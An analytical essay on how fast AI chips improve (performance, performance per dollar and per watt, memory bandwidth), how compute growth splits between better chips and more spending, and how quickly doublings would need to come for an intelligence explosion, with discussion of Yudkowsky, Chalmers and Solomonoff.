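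An older analysis by Epoch AI also suggests this. It treated performance with and without Tensor Cores as separate trends, so the jump between them did not count as growth. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that Epoch AI found 16-bit performance growing 36% a year, compared with 62% in their own analysis. The difference is 0.26 doublings a year, close to the 0.28 above, though Epoch AI also included many other kinds of chip.

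Del Sozzo and colleagues object to separating the two trends because Tensor Cores and ordinary cores compete for the same space on the chip. They have a good case when describing the past, since AI developers did get the tenfold gain. A forecast depends more on whether similar gains remain. The next two gains, from 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, have already arrived, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) finds little or no room to shrink numbers further. NVIDIA has also begun to build each GPU from two large pieces of silicon, which raises the performance of "one chip" partly by making it bigger. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that their trends will continue at the same rates. Still, a 2015 forecast that excluded all one-time gains would have missed the Tensor Cores, so a doubling time of 2.7 years may be too pessimistic.

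### What the average dollar buys

A company that builds datacentres cares less about the best chip than about what its money buys. Epoch AI measured this for 24 chips from several makers, using sales in each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025:

performance per dollar = combined performance of all chips sold / total spending on them

A chip that accounts for half the spending has half the weight. To compare chips that use different precisions, Epoch AI multiplied operations per second by the number of bits. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second gets the same score as one that performs 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations, so halving the precision does not by itself raise a chip's score.

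Performance per dollar grew 49% a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66% growth a year, or a doubling time of 2.3 to 1.4 years. Without the inflation adjustment, growth was 45% a year.

Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, a pace at which doubling takes twelve years. It then sped up to roughly a doubling each year as buyers switched to Blackwell, NVIDIA's generation after the H100. By Epoch AI's figures, Blackwell's share of spending rose from zero in the third quarter of 2024 to 79% by the end of 2025. Each chip's performance per dollar hardly changed over that period, so nearly all the improvement came from buyers moving to newer chips.

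The estimate also depends on the method of calculation, because the data cover only twelve quarters and one large change of generation. A fitted line gives growth in performance per dollar of 49% a year, while the 2.5-fold rise from the first quarter to the last works out to 40% a year. The fitted line is steeper because performance per dollar was flat or falling in the first few quarters. Over the longer period since the early 2010s, Epoch AI estimates a doubling time of about 2.5 years.

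The adjustment for precision is also incomplete. Even after it, Epoch AI finds that the GB300, the top Blackwell chip in its data, has roughly 200 times the performance of NVIDIA's P100 from 2016. At 16 bits the ratio is about 118. The rest of the gain comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which NVIDIA sped up by more than the reduction in bits would explain, and developers who can't use 4-bit numbers don't get it.

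NVIDIA now sells Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, in volume, but neither Epoch AI's data nor Del Sozzo and colleagues' sample includes it. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs have led the company to revise its pricing. Rubin could bring another jump like Blackwell's, or higher prices could offset much of the gain.

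### The newest estimates of performance per watt

The most commonly quoted figure for AI chips is that their energy efficiency grows by 40% a year, which doubles it in 2.1 years. The figure comes from Rahman (2024), *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips, updated in November 2026, repeats the 40% but gives an inconsistent doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean growth of 29%. The 2.7 probably comes from Epoch AI's 2023 study, which, in the copy on Longterm Wiki, gives 2.7 years for GPUs in general and 3.0 for those used in machine learning. The overview's own example is closer to the slower rate. NVIDIA's B200 from 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020, which is a doubling every 2.5 years.

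Google has published newer figures for its TPUs, the AI chips it designs for its own datacentres. According to Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, peak performance per watt of a full TPU supercomputer rose 29.3-fold between 2017 and 2025. That is a doubling every 1.6 years, almost the same as for NVIDIA's top chips. But the first supercomputer used 16-bit numbers and the last used 8-bit ones, which doubled its speed. With 16-bit numbers throughout, performance per watt rose 14.7-fold, doubling every 2.1 years.

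*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers machines from many owners, found slower growth of 34% a year, or a doubling every 2.4 years. Almost all of the gain came from better chips.

Rubin may not improve on Blackwell at all by this measure. Each Rubin GPU performs 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to NVIDIA's specifications as reproduced in Wccftech's *Nvidia Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years*. AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, a secondary source, lists a rated power of 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts. That works out to between 1.7 and 2.2 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with 2.05 trillion for the B300, the top Blackwell chip in Del Sozzo and colleagues' sample.

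At 16-bit precision, performance per watt has recently doubled every two to two and a half years, and Rubin makes a faster rate less likely. Estimates of shorter doubling times either include the gains of 2016 and 2017 or count a switch to fewer bits.

### Two generations compared

The P100 (2016) and the B300 (2025) are nine years apart, long enough to give meaningful doubling times. Most of the table's figures come from Del Sozzo and colleagues. The inflation-adjusted price ratio of 5.5 comes from Epoch AI and is for the GB300, a version of the B300. The calculation also uses the P100's power rating of 250 watts.

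| Measure | P100 | B300 | Ratio | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peak performance at the lowest precision (trillion operations/s) | 19 (16-bit) | 14,000 (4-bit) | 737 | 0.9 years |
| Peak performance at 16 bits | 19 | 2,250 | 118 | 1.3 years |
| 16-bit performance per watt | 0.08 | 2.05 | 27 | 1.9 years |
| 16-bit performance per dollar | – | – | 22 | 2.0 years |
| Memory bandwidth (billion bytes/s) | 732 | 7,700 | 10.5 | 2.7 years |
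| 16-bit operations per byte of bandwidth | 26 | 292 | 11 | 2.6 years |

In the first row, the chip appears 737 times better. Comparing at the same precision reduces this to 118 times, and dividing by the increase in power or price reduces it further, to between 22 and 27. These figures still include the gain from Tensor Cores, which the P100 lacked.

The last row shows how many operations a program must do on each byte it fetches from memory to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy, so a higher number is not an improvement. The number rose from 26 for the P100 to 292 for the B300. If a program does fewer operations per byte than this, it hits what engineers call the memory wall, where the arithmetic units stand idle while they wait for data and extra peak performance does not make the program faster.

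Memory bandwidth limits some AI work much sooner than the rest. Training usually processes many pieces of text together, so the chip can reuse each number it fetches. When a model writes an answer, it produces one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each token. Serving many users together lets the chip use each parameter it reads for all of them, but each user's conversation also takes up memory and bandwidth. For generating text, the 2.7-year doubling time of bandwidth can therefore be a better guide to how fast chips improve than the 1.3-year doubling time of peak performance.

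NVIDIA appears to have designed Rubin with this in mind. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) calculates that Rubin has 2.74 times the memory bandwidth of the GB300 and between 1.6 and 5 times its peak performance, depending on precision. At 16-bit precision, bandwidth grew faster than peak performance, which is unusual.

### Common errors

**Mixing precisions.** "Huang's law", named after NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang, is the claim that AI chips improve much faster than Moore's law predicts. In 2024, Huang showed a thousandfold gain in eight years, or a doubling every 0.8 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that this figure compares 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second on the P100 with 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second on the B200. Dropping from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of four, and skipping zeros accounts for a factor of two. The remaining factor of 132 gives a doubling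 time of 1.1 years, which still includes the gains from introducing Tensor Cores and using two pieces of silicon.

A newer claim of this kind, in a Wccftech headline, is that compute has grown 40 million times in ten years. Better chips can't explain most of that growth, because Rubin's best 4-bit performance is only about 2,600 times the P100's 16-bit performance. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* gives the Rubin figure as 50,000 trillion operations a second. Precision also matters more for Rubin than for earlier chips. For a datacentre with 40,000 Rubin GPUs, NVIDIA lists 2,000 billion billion operations a second at 4 bits and 160 billion billion at 16 bits. The 4-bit figure is 12.5 times higher, although 16-bit numbers have only four times as many bits.

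Peak performance overstates what a chip achieves in sustained use, because the chip can reach its peak only at a clock speed it can't hold for long without overheating. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) says that peak operations per watt also don't predict the energy a real AI service uses, because most of the energy goes into moving data.

Achieved performance can grow more slowly or faster than peak performance. Peak performance per watt rose 5.6-fold from Google's TPU v5p (2023) to its successor Ironwood (2025), but operational carbon emissions per calculation, which Google works out from measured performance per watt, fell only 3.7-fold. *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Hsiao, 2026) reports NVIDIA's claim that a Rubin system produces about ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a Blackwell system. Rubin's 16-bit performance per watt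 is almost the same as Blackwell's, so if the claim holds, the gain must come from 4-bit arithmetic, faster memory, software and better connections between chips. Buyers with other workloads may see a much smaller gain.

The best independent check is MLPerf, a set of standard training tasks on which companies submit timed results. *CEO-DC* (2025) took the most energy-efficient runs of each year and found that performance doubled every 15 months on average and energy efficiency every 23. But efficiency took 69 months to double on an older image-recognition task and only 10 months on fine-tuning a language model. Companies probably find many software improvements soon after a task is introduced, so results on newer tasks may overstate how fast the hardware improves.

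A doubling time measured over too few years can be misleading. Google's TPU supercomputers gained only 6% in peak performance per watt between 2021 and 2023, a rate at which doubling would take more than 20 years. Over the next two years, the doubling time was under ten months.

List prices can distort measurements of performance per dollar, because NVIDIA usually publishes no official price for its best chips and large buyers negotiate. Del Sozzo and colleagues found release prices for only 68 of their 102 chips. Epoch AI gives the H100's release price as $34,000 but estimates that buyers paid about $26,000 in 2025, which raises its performance per dollar by 31%. If a trend starts with list prices and ends with negotiated ones, the discount will look like technical progress. Google and Amazon also pay roughly the manufacturing cost for chips they design themselves, without NVIDIA's large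 profit margin, so those chips look cheaper in Epoch AI's data than they would be for an outside buyer.

Tracking only the best chip can hide improvement in the average purchase. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e has the highest performance per dollar, about 2.5 times the average for purchases at the end of 2025. It first appears in the third quarter of 2024, and no chip in the data has beaten it since. Over the same period, the performance bought by the average dollar more than doubled.

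### Which measures still double in about eighteen months

In the table, "about eighteen months" means between 15 and 21 months.

| Measure | Doubling time | About eighteen months? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit peak performance, NVIDIA datacentre chips (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 1.3–1.4 years | Yes |
| 32-bit peak performance, same chips | 1.5–1.7 years | Yes |
| Measured training performance on MLPerf (*CEO-DC*) | 1.25 years, varying widely by task | Yes, just |
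| Performance per dollar of the average purchase since 2023, adjusted for precision (Epoch AI) | 1.7 years (1.4–2.3) | Yes, but uncertain |
| 16-bit peak performance per watt, top NVIDIA chips (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 1.57 years | Yes, but about 2.7 without the one-time gains |
| Measured energy efficiency on MLPerf (*CEO-DC*) | 1.9 years, varying widely by task | No |
| 16-bit performance per dollar at release prices, NVIDIA datacentre chips (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 2.0 years | No |
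| 16-bit peak performance per watt, Google's TPU supercomputers (Jouppi and colleagues) | 2.1 years | No |
| Peak performance per watt of AI supercomputers (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*) | 2.4 years | No |
| 64-bit peak performance, NVIDIA datacentre chips (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 2.0–3.8 years | No |
| Memory bandwidth, same chips | 2.7–3.4 years | No |

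## Separating better chips from more chips

At a fixed precision, even the fastest estimates give AI chips a doubling time of about fifteen months. The compute used to train the largest language models doubles about every five months. Most of the difference comes from companies buying far more chips each year and training each model for longer.

### Splitting growth in logarithms

When several causes multiply, their shares add up to 100% only in logarithms. The share of compute growth that comes from better chips is

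ln(growth factor of performance per dollar) / ln(growth factor of compute)

In Epoch AI's figures from November 2026, performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 a year, training compute by a factor of 5, and the computing power of the chips companies sell each quarter by a factor of 2.5. On a logarithmic scale, better chips therefore account for 25% of the growth in training compute (ln 1.49 / ln 5) and 44% of the growth in computing power sold (ln 1.49 / ln 2.5).

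The 49% gain from better chips also applies to every chip bought with the extra money. Comparing it directly with the 400% gain from more chips therefore understates the contribution of better chips, putting it at only 12%.

Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar improves by between 36% and 66% a year. Depending on the true rate, better chips account for 19% to 31% of the growth in training compute and 34% to 55% of the growth in chip sales.

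Training costs provide a check on the first split. They grow by a factor of 3.5 a year, and 3.5 × 1.49 is 5.2, very close to the measured factor of 5 for training compute. Costs rise partly because training runs last longer, since using the same chips for twice as long costs about twice as much. Epoch AI finds that the training time of leading language models has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. Dividing 5 by 1.49 and by 1.4 leaves a factor of 2.4 a year for growth in spending on the chips used to train a model at any one time.

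| Quantity | Yearly growth | Doublings a year | Share of growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Training compute** | 5× | 2.32 | 100% |
| Performance per dollar | 1.49× | 0.58 | 25% |
| Longer training runs | 1.4× | 0.49 | 21% |
| More spending on chips in use | 2.4× | 1.26 | 54% |
| **Computing power of chips sold** | 2.5× | 1.32 | 100% |
| Performance per dollar | 1.49× | 0.58 | 44% |
| More spending | 1.68× | 0.75 | 56% |

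Another method counts chips instead of dollars. Epoch AI did this for large models since 2018 and found that performance per chip grew 1.41 times a year, the number of chips 1.69 times and training time 1.53 times. These account for 27%, 41% and 33% of the growth in training compute. A more expensive chip counts as a better chip here, so the two methods don't have to agree, but better chips account for about a quarter of the growth under both. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the growth in performance per chip from 1.4 to 1.6 times a year.

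AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that the world's total supply of compute would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, with 1.35 from more efficient chips and 1.65 from making more of them. It measured efficiency physically, as performance per unit of chip area. By that measure, better chips account for 37% of the growth, somewhat less than the 44% from a measure based on dollars.

### The split changes from year to year

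Better chips and more chips contribute unevenly to growth in computing power, which an average share does not show. Multiplying spending by performance per dollar in Epoch AI's quarterly data gives the computing power sold each quarter, which can then be split between the two causes.

| Period | Computing power sold | Spending | Performance per dollar | Share from better chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
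| Q1 2023 to Q1 2024 | 6.1× | 5.9× | 1.03× | 2% |
| Q1 2024 to Q1 2025 | 3.2× | 1.9× | 1.7× | 46% |
| Q1 2025 to Q4 2025 (nine months) | 2.1× | 1.4× | 1.45× | 51% |

Higher spending accounted for almost all of the sixfold surge in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Better chips later supplied about half of the growth, because buyers were switching to Blackwell while spending rose more slowly. That kind of switch can happen only once per generation, so the contribution of better chips should shrink again until Rubin makes up a large part of sales.

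The same arithmetic works for a single supplier. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which helps Google produce its TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the total computing power of those shipments doubled. The average chip was therefore 2/1.65, or about 1.21, times as powerful as the quarter before, and more than 70% of the growth came from shipping more chips.

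### Why training compute outruns chip sales

Training compute grows 5x per year, while the computing power of new chips grows 2.5x, a difference of a factor of 2 each year. Longer training runs account for a factor of 1.4. The remaining factor of 1.43 comes from each record-setting run using a larger share of the world's chips than the last, though this estimate is rough because the trend in training compute starts in 2020 and the one in chip sales starts in 2024. Neither the length of runs nor their share of the world's chips can keep growing indefinitely.

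Training time has an economic limit. A developer who waits can start with better chips and better methods, so a run that lasts too long ends up behind one that began later. Suppose that the value of a month of training grows at a continuous rate g with the date on which the run starts. A run of L years that ends on a given date then achieves an amount proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

which is highest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3 times a year and hardware 1.35 times, so g is ln(4.05), or 1.40, and the best length is 8.6 months. On the current trend, runs will reach it around May 2027, though the 90% confidence interval stretches from August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing replaced the lost growth, training compute would then grow 3.6 times a year and double every 6.5 months.

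Faster progress shortens the optimal training run. If algorithms improved tenfold each year, the optimal run would last only 4.6 months. Longer training runs have contributed to compute growth, but an intelligence explosion could shorten them and so slow that growth.

The other source is the leading developers' share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year while the world's stock tripled each year. If both companies grow at OpenAI's rate from a combined 20% share, and the world's stock keeps tripling, their share reaches about 80% within five years.

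World growth has since slowed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth in 8-bit computing capacity over the latest year at 2.6-fold. If that rate held while the two companies' capacity grew fourfold a year, their share would double every 1.6 years and reach 80% in early 2029. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the industry. For the industry to grow fourfold a year, spending would have to rise by a factor of 4/1.49, or about 2.7, each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $7 trillion in 2029. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise about that much in early 2024, to the disbelief of investors and chipmakers.

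### Growth in electricity use

The growth in power use equals the growth in compute divided by the growth in performance per watt. If the compute from new chips grows 2.5 times a year and performance per watt grows 1.4 times, the power that each year's chips need grows 1.8 times a year and doubles every 14 months. Better efficiency accounts for 37% of the growth in compute, and greater power use for the other 63%.

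The largest datacentres provide separate evidence of how fast efficiency is improving. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that since mid-2024 the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten. Computing capacity has therefore grown about 43% a year faster than power (1.71 doublings a year against 1.20), which is close to the 40% efficiency gain for chips. OpenAI's power use tripled each year while its compute quadrupled, but these figures can't confirm the efficiency gain because Epoch AI calculated the compute from the power and the specifications of the chips.

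The AI chips that companies had bought by January 2026 would draw more than 10 gigawatts, not counting the rest of the server or the cooling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. If that power draw grew 1.8-fold a year, it would reach about 180 gigawatts five years later. This is more than all American homes use, since a gigawatt is enough for roughly a million of them. If performance per watt still doubled every eighteen months, the same compute would need about 97 gigawatts, so the slowdown in efficiency nearly doubles the power required.

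### Budgets and supply

Companies pay for most AI chips and datacentres out of their capital expenditure, the money they spend on lasting assets. Epoch AI compared this spending with the operating cash flow of five of the largest builders (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle). Since 2023, their capital expenditure has grown about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23%. On these trends, spending overtakes cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. After that, the companies as a group need savings, loans or new shares to keep increasing their spending. Oracle has already passed this point, while Microsoft would reach it only in 2028.

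So far the companies have kept increasing their spending. The research firm TrendForce expects nine cloud companies to spend $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. S&P Global Ratings expects six American companies to spend more than they earn from operations in both years and to recover only by 2029, according to Sina's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026).

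Financial analysts expect growth in hyperscalers' capital spending to stop soon. In the consensus forecast shown in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, spending rises from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stays between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion until 2030. This forecast deserves some scepticism because analysts' consensus for 2026 rose by about half in six months, from about $485 billion in January 2026 to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

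Borrowing could postpone the limit. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind datacentres and chips for Anthropic, which announced the programme when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Most of the loans depend on support from Google or Broadcom, which would cover part of the losses if the payments stopped. But investors also lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support, at 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%. This is good evidence that lenders will finance the next few years of growth, but weaker evidence that they will finance a longer run, because they are betting on revenue that also has to keep rising. AI investment is already approaching 1% of world economic output, and at 70% growth a year it would reach 10% in a little over four years.

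More money does not always buy proportionally more compute. Memory now makes up 63% of the component costs of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the supply of fast memory and of advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor, limited the output of AI chips more than the supply of processors did. When parts are scarce, some of the extra spending only raises their price. TrendForce attributes part of the expected increase in AI server revenue to more expensive components, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026).

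If spending grows by a factor of 2.06 in 2026 and the computing power of chips sold grows by a factor of 2.5, each dollar buys 21% more computing power than the year before, well below the 49% trend. This comparison is rough because capital expenditure includes land and buildings for chips that will arrive later. Still, multiplying the spending forecasts by 1.49 will probably overestimate the compute purchased.

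### Do longer lead times slow investment?

Epoch AI argues that the growth of compute will slow well before the money runs out, because bigger projects take longer. Investors don't know what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so they prefer to pay for a smaller increase, see what it earns and then decide on the next. Each increase requires larger facilities, which take longer to build, so investors wait longer each time to see the results.

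| What a developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a datacentre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large datacentre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

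From these estimates, Epoch AI concludes that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and that stock was growing 2.2 times a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. The longer lead times would delay this to around 2035 and reduce average growth over the decade to about 1.5 times a year. Epoch AI acknowledges that the effect could be considerably smaller, since political will, early permits or automated construction might shorten the delays. xAI, for example, built its first Colossus datacentre in 122 days.

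Most developments since then point against an early slowdown. OpenAI's spending on compute was growing faster than before, and was on course to triple to $50 billion in 2026. Investors lent $15.2 billion for Anthropic's datacentres before construction began. Epoch AI had expected Meta's Hyperion datacentre to pass 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030. It now expects Hyperion to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028, which probably takes at least 1.5 gigawatts. Based on satellite images, permits and company statements, gigawatt datacentres typically take 2.1 years from the start of construction, and companies are building many of them in parallel.

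Chip sales fit the argument better. Their yearly growth factor has more than halved since the 2023 surge, and Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown. Those signs are not statistically significant, and they may reflect a lull between chip generations, because the data end before NVIDIA's first Rubin sales.

The leading developers could speed up while the industry slowed down because they took over compute that others had already built. For example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from xAI, which requires no new datacentre or chip factory. But chip rental prices rose by about 30% in 2026, so spare compute is already getting scarce. Lead times should matter much more once the developers have used it up, perhaps around 2029. A new chip factory takes four to five years to build, so much of the supply for 2030 and 2031 depends on factories that companies have to start about now.

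### Growth without rising budgets

If spending stopped rising, the total stock of compute would still grow quickly for a while. Suppose the total computing power of the chips sold each year had been growing 2.5 times a year. Recent purchases would then make up so much of the stock that it would equal only about 1.1 years of sales at the current pace. Another year of purchases would roughly double it, even if chips did not improve.

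The table assumes that spending stays constant after inflation, performance per dollar keeps growing 1.49 times a year and no chips wear out.

| Year after spending levels off | Growth of the stock during the year | Stock compared with the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.1× | 2.1× |
| 2 | 1.8× | 3.8× |
| 3 | 1.7× | 6.3× |
| 4 | 1.6× | 10× |
| 5 | 1.55× | 16× |

If spending stayed on trend, the stock would grow 98-fold in those five years. If performance per dollar doubled only every 2.5 years, as it has since the early 2010s, the factor of 16 would fall to 11. Replacing chips after five years would make little difference, because the oldest chips contribute little.

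A limit on electricity would slow growth more. If datacentres could get no more power, compute could grow only as owners replaced old chips with more efficient ones, which would multiply it by about 1.4 each year, or 5.4 over five years.

The change would be more abrupt for a single training run, because its compute depends on the chips available at the time and not on an accumulating stock of purchases. Once runs reach their best length and their budgets stop growing, training compute grows only through better chips, and its doubling time rises from 5.2 months to 1.7 years.

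## Working out how fast the doublings would have to come

To find the doubling time that an intelligence explosion needs, choose a gain in effective compute and the time in which it has to happen. Then

number of doublings = log₂(gain)

required doubling time = time allowed / number of doublings

A thousandfold gain takes ten doublings, or 15 years at eighteen months each. Fitting all ten into one year would require a doubling every 36.5 days, or about five weeks. A millionfold gain takes twenty doublings, or 30 years at the same rate, and fitting them into one year would require a doubling about every 18 days.

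| Gain | Doublings | Time if each takes 18 months | Time if each takes 3.6 months | Doubling time needed to finish in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10× | 3.3 | 5 years | 1 year | 110 days |
| 1,000× | 10 | 15 years | 3 years | 37 days |
| 1,000,000× | 20 | 30 years | 6 years | 18 days |
| 10,000,000× | 23 | 35 years | 7 years | 16 days |

The fourth column uses Genewein and colleagues' tenfold yearly growth in effective compute. To grow a thousandfold in a year instead, effective compute would have to double three times as fast as it does today. If the whole gain had to come from better chips, starting from a doubling time of eighteen months, the hardware doublings would have to come fifteen times as fast.

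Better chips would probably not have to supply all the doublings. If spending and algorithms kept adding their 2.9 doublings a year, chips would have to supply the other seven, or one every 52 days. These existing trends help surprisingly little because they can't contribute much in only a year.

### Choosing the size of the gain

The thousandfold figure is Davidson and colleagues' rough estimate for one step between generations of GPT models. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that effective training compute grew by a factor of 100,000 to a million from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which is two such steps. Counting improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting and tool use, brings the factor closer to ten million. These figures imply a factor of 320 to 3,200 per step, or 8.3 to 11.6 doublings, so the required doubling time is between 31 and 44 days.

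The number of steps matters more. Nobody has observed how much effective compute separates an AI that matches human researchers from one that far surpasses them, and the next thousandfold gain may add more or less capability than the last. Unlike effective compute, intelligence also has no natural unit, so what counts as a doubling depends on the scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress has been roughly linear in Elo points, the usual rating scale. Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

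Another way to calculate the required doubling time is to start from how much faster progress has to be, which avoids estimating how many doublings superhuman AI would take. If five years of progress at the current pace must fit into six months, progress has to be ten times as fast, and the doubling time of effective compute falls from 3.6 months to 11 days. The range of 2.7 to 4.1 months for today's doubling time gives 8 to 12 days. This approach works only if capability keeps its present relationship to effective compute. It fits the usual definition of an intelligence explosion, years of advances within months, better than a fixed thousandfold gain does.

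### Doublings that get shorter

The doubling time could also shorten progressively as AI takes over the research, rather than drop to five weeks in one jump. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, gave a famous version of this argument in a 1996 essay. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes its premise that "computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work". Subjective time is time as the researcher experiences it. For people it matches the calendar, so past data fit a doubling every two calendar years and a doubling every two subjective years equally well. But a digital researcher who thinks twice as fast as a person gets through two subjective years of work in one calendar year.

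The first doubling after AI reaches human level therefore takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

after which computing speed would be infinite. Ord attributes this series to an article that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, but Solomonoff's model was different and the series doesn't appear in it.

The same sum works for any starting point. If the first doubling takes T years and each later one takes q times as long as the one before, N doublings take

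T(1 − q^N) / (1 − q)

When q is below 1, q^N shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings take only T/(1 − q) years. When q equals 1, N doublings take N × T years. In the table, the first doubling takes eighteen months.

| q | Ten doublings (1,000×) | Twenty doublings (1,000,000×) | All doublings | Length of the tenth doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 24 years | 86 years | never | 3.5 years |
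| 1 | 15 years | 30 years | never | 18 months |
| 0.9 | 9.8 years | 13.2 years | 15 years | 7 months |
| 0.5 | 3.0 years | 3.0 years | 3 years | 1 day |

With q = 0.9, growth goes to infinity in theory, but for a long time it would not look like an explosion. The first thousandfold gain takes almost ten years. The pace does not reach ten doublings in a single year until 22 doublings have passed, which takes about thirteen and a half years. By then chips would be four million times better than at the start, so physical limits might stop the growth before it became explosive.

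With q = 0.5, the explosive growth comes early, but the model soon requires absurdly short doubling times. The tenth doubling would have to take about a day and the twentieth 90 seconds, including the time to design, manufacture and install the new chips. Ord shows that growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time if each round of improvement takes at least some minimum time.

No value of q gives ten doublings within a year if the first one takes eighteen months. The first doubling has to be short as well:

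| q | Longest first doubling that allows ten in a year | Speed-up needed from 18 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37 days | 15× |
| 0.9 | 56 days | 10× |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 3× |

An explosion that fits into a year therefore needs an initial jump in speed, even if the doubling times then shrink quickly. AI could provide that jump by adding a lot of researchers when it first becomes good enough to do the work.

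Chalmers distinguishes a speed explosion, in which faster chips lead to faster designers, from an intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a more intelligent one. Either could happen without the other. Chalmers also combines them by supposing that every two subjective years produce a machine that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Each generation would then take half as long as the last, so the total time would approach a limit of four years. After ten generations, with less than two days left, the machines would be about a thousand times faster but only 2.6 times as intelligent.

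The intelligence half of the argument also needs what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail if a 10% gain led to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Those gains would compound to a total of about 21%, however many generations followed.

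Yudkowsky later stopped endorsing the argument from hardware trends, according to Chalmers, who also thought that software was the larger obstacle to human-level AI. Yudkowsky returned to the series in 2008, starting it at eighteen months, to show how a strong feedback loop differs from a weak one. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he imagined Intel's engineers receiving computers from ten years in the future, and guessed that doublings would come every seventeen months instead of eighteen, because computers were not what limited the engineers. But if the engineers themselves ran on the chips, hardware from six doublings ahead would make everything happen 64 times as fast.

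In the same thought experiment, a long stall in chip technology would cause little delay in calendar time. Suppose the digital engineers start in 2008 and, after twelve subjective years, reach a problem that takes them ten more subjective years to solve. They have had eight doublings by then and think 256 times as fast as at the start, so those ten years pass in two calendar weeks. Yudkowsky called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". It requires the engineers' tools, experiments and factories to speed up along with their thoughts.

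### Solomonoff's model

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, modelled a growing number of machine researchers instead of researchers who think ever faster. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1, when the community is still human. Then

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = a·c

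In the first equation, R is the yearly spending on machine researchers, and each dollar buys more of them as computing gets cheaper. At R = 1, one year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community. In the second equation, the growth rate of computing power per dollar is proportional to the size of the research community, c. Solomonoff assumed that people alone would double computing power per dollar every four years, which sets a at ln 2 / 4, or 0.173. When machines match the human community in size, c is 2 and the doubling time falls to two years.

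Dividing the second equation by the first shows that x rises with the square of c. Substituting this back gives

dc/dt = R + a(c² − 1)/2

The c² makes the community grow faster than exponentially, so it reaches infinity in a finite time for any positive R. Solomonoff calculated that this would take 4.62 years at R = 1, 11.11 years at R = 0.1 and 21.51 years at R = 0.01. Solving the equation exactly gives 4.52, 11.00 and 21.38 years. Spending a hundredth as much makes the wait almost five times as long.

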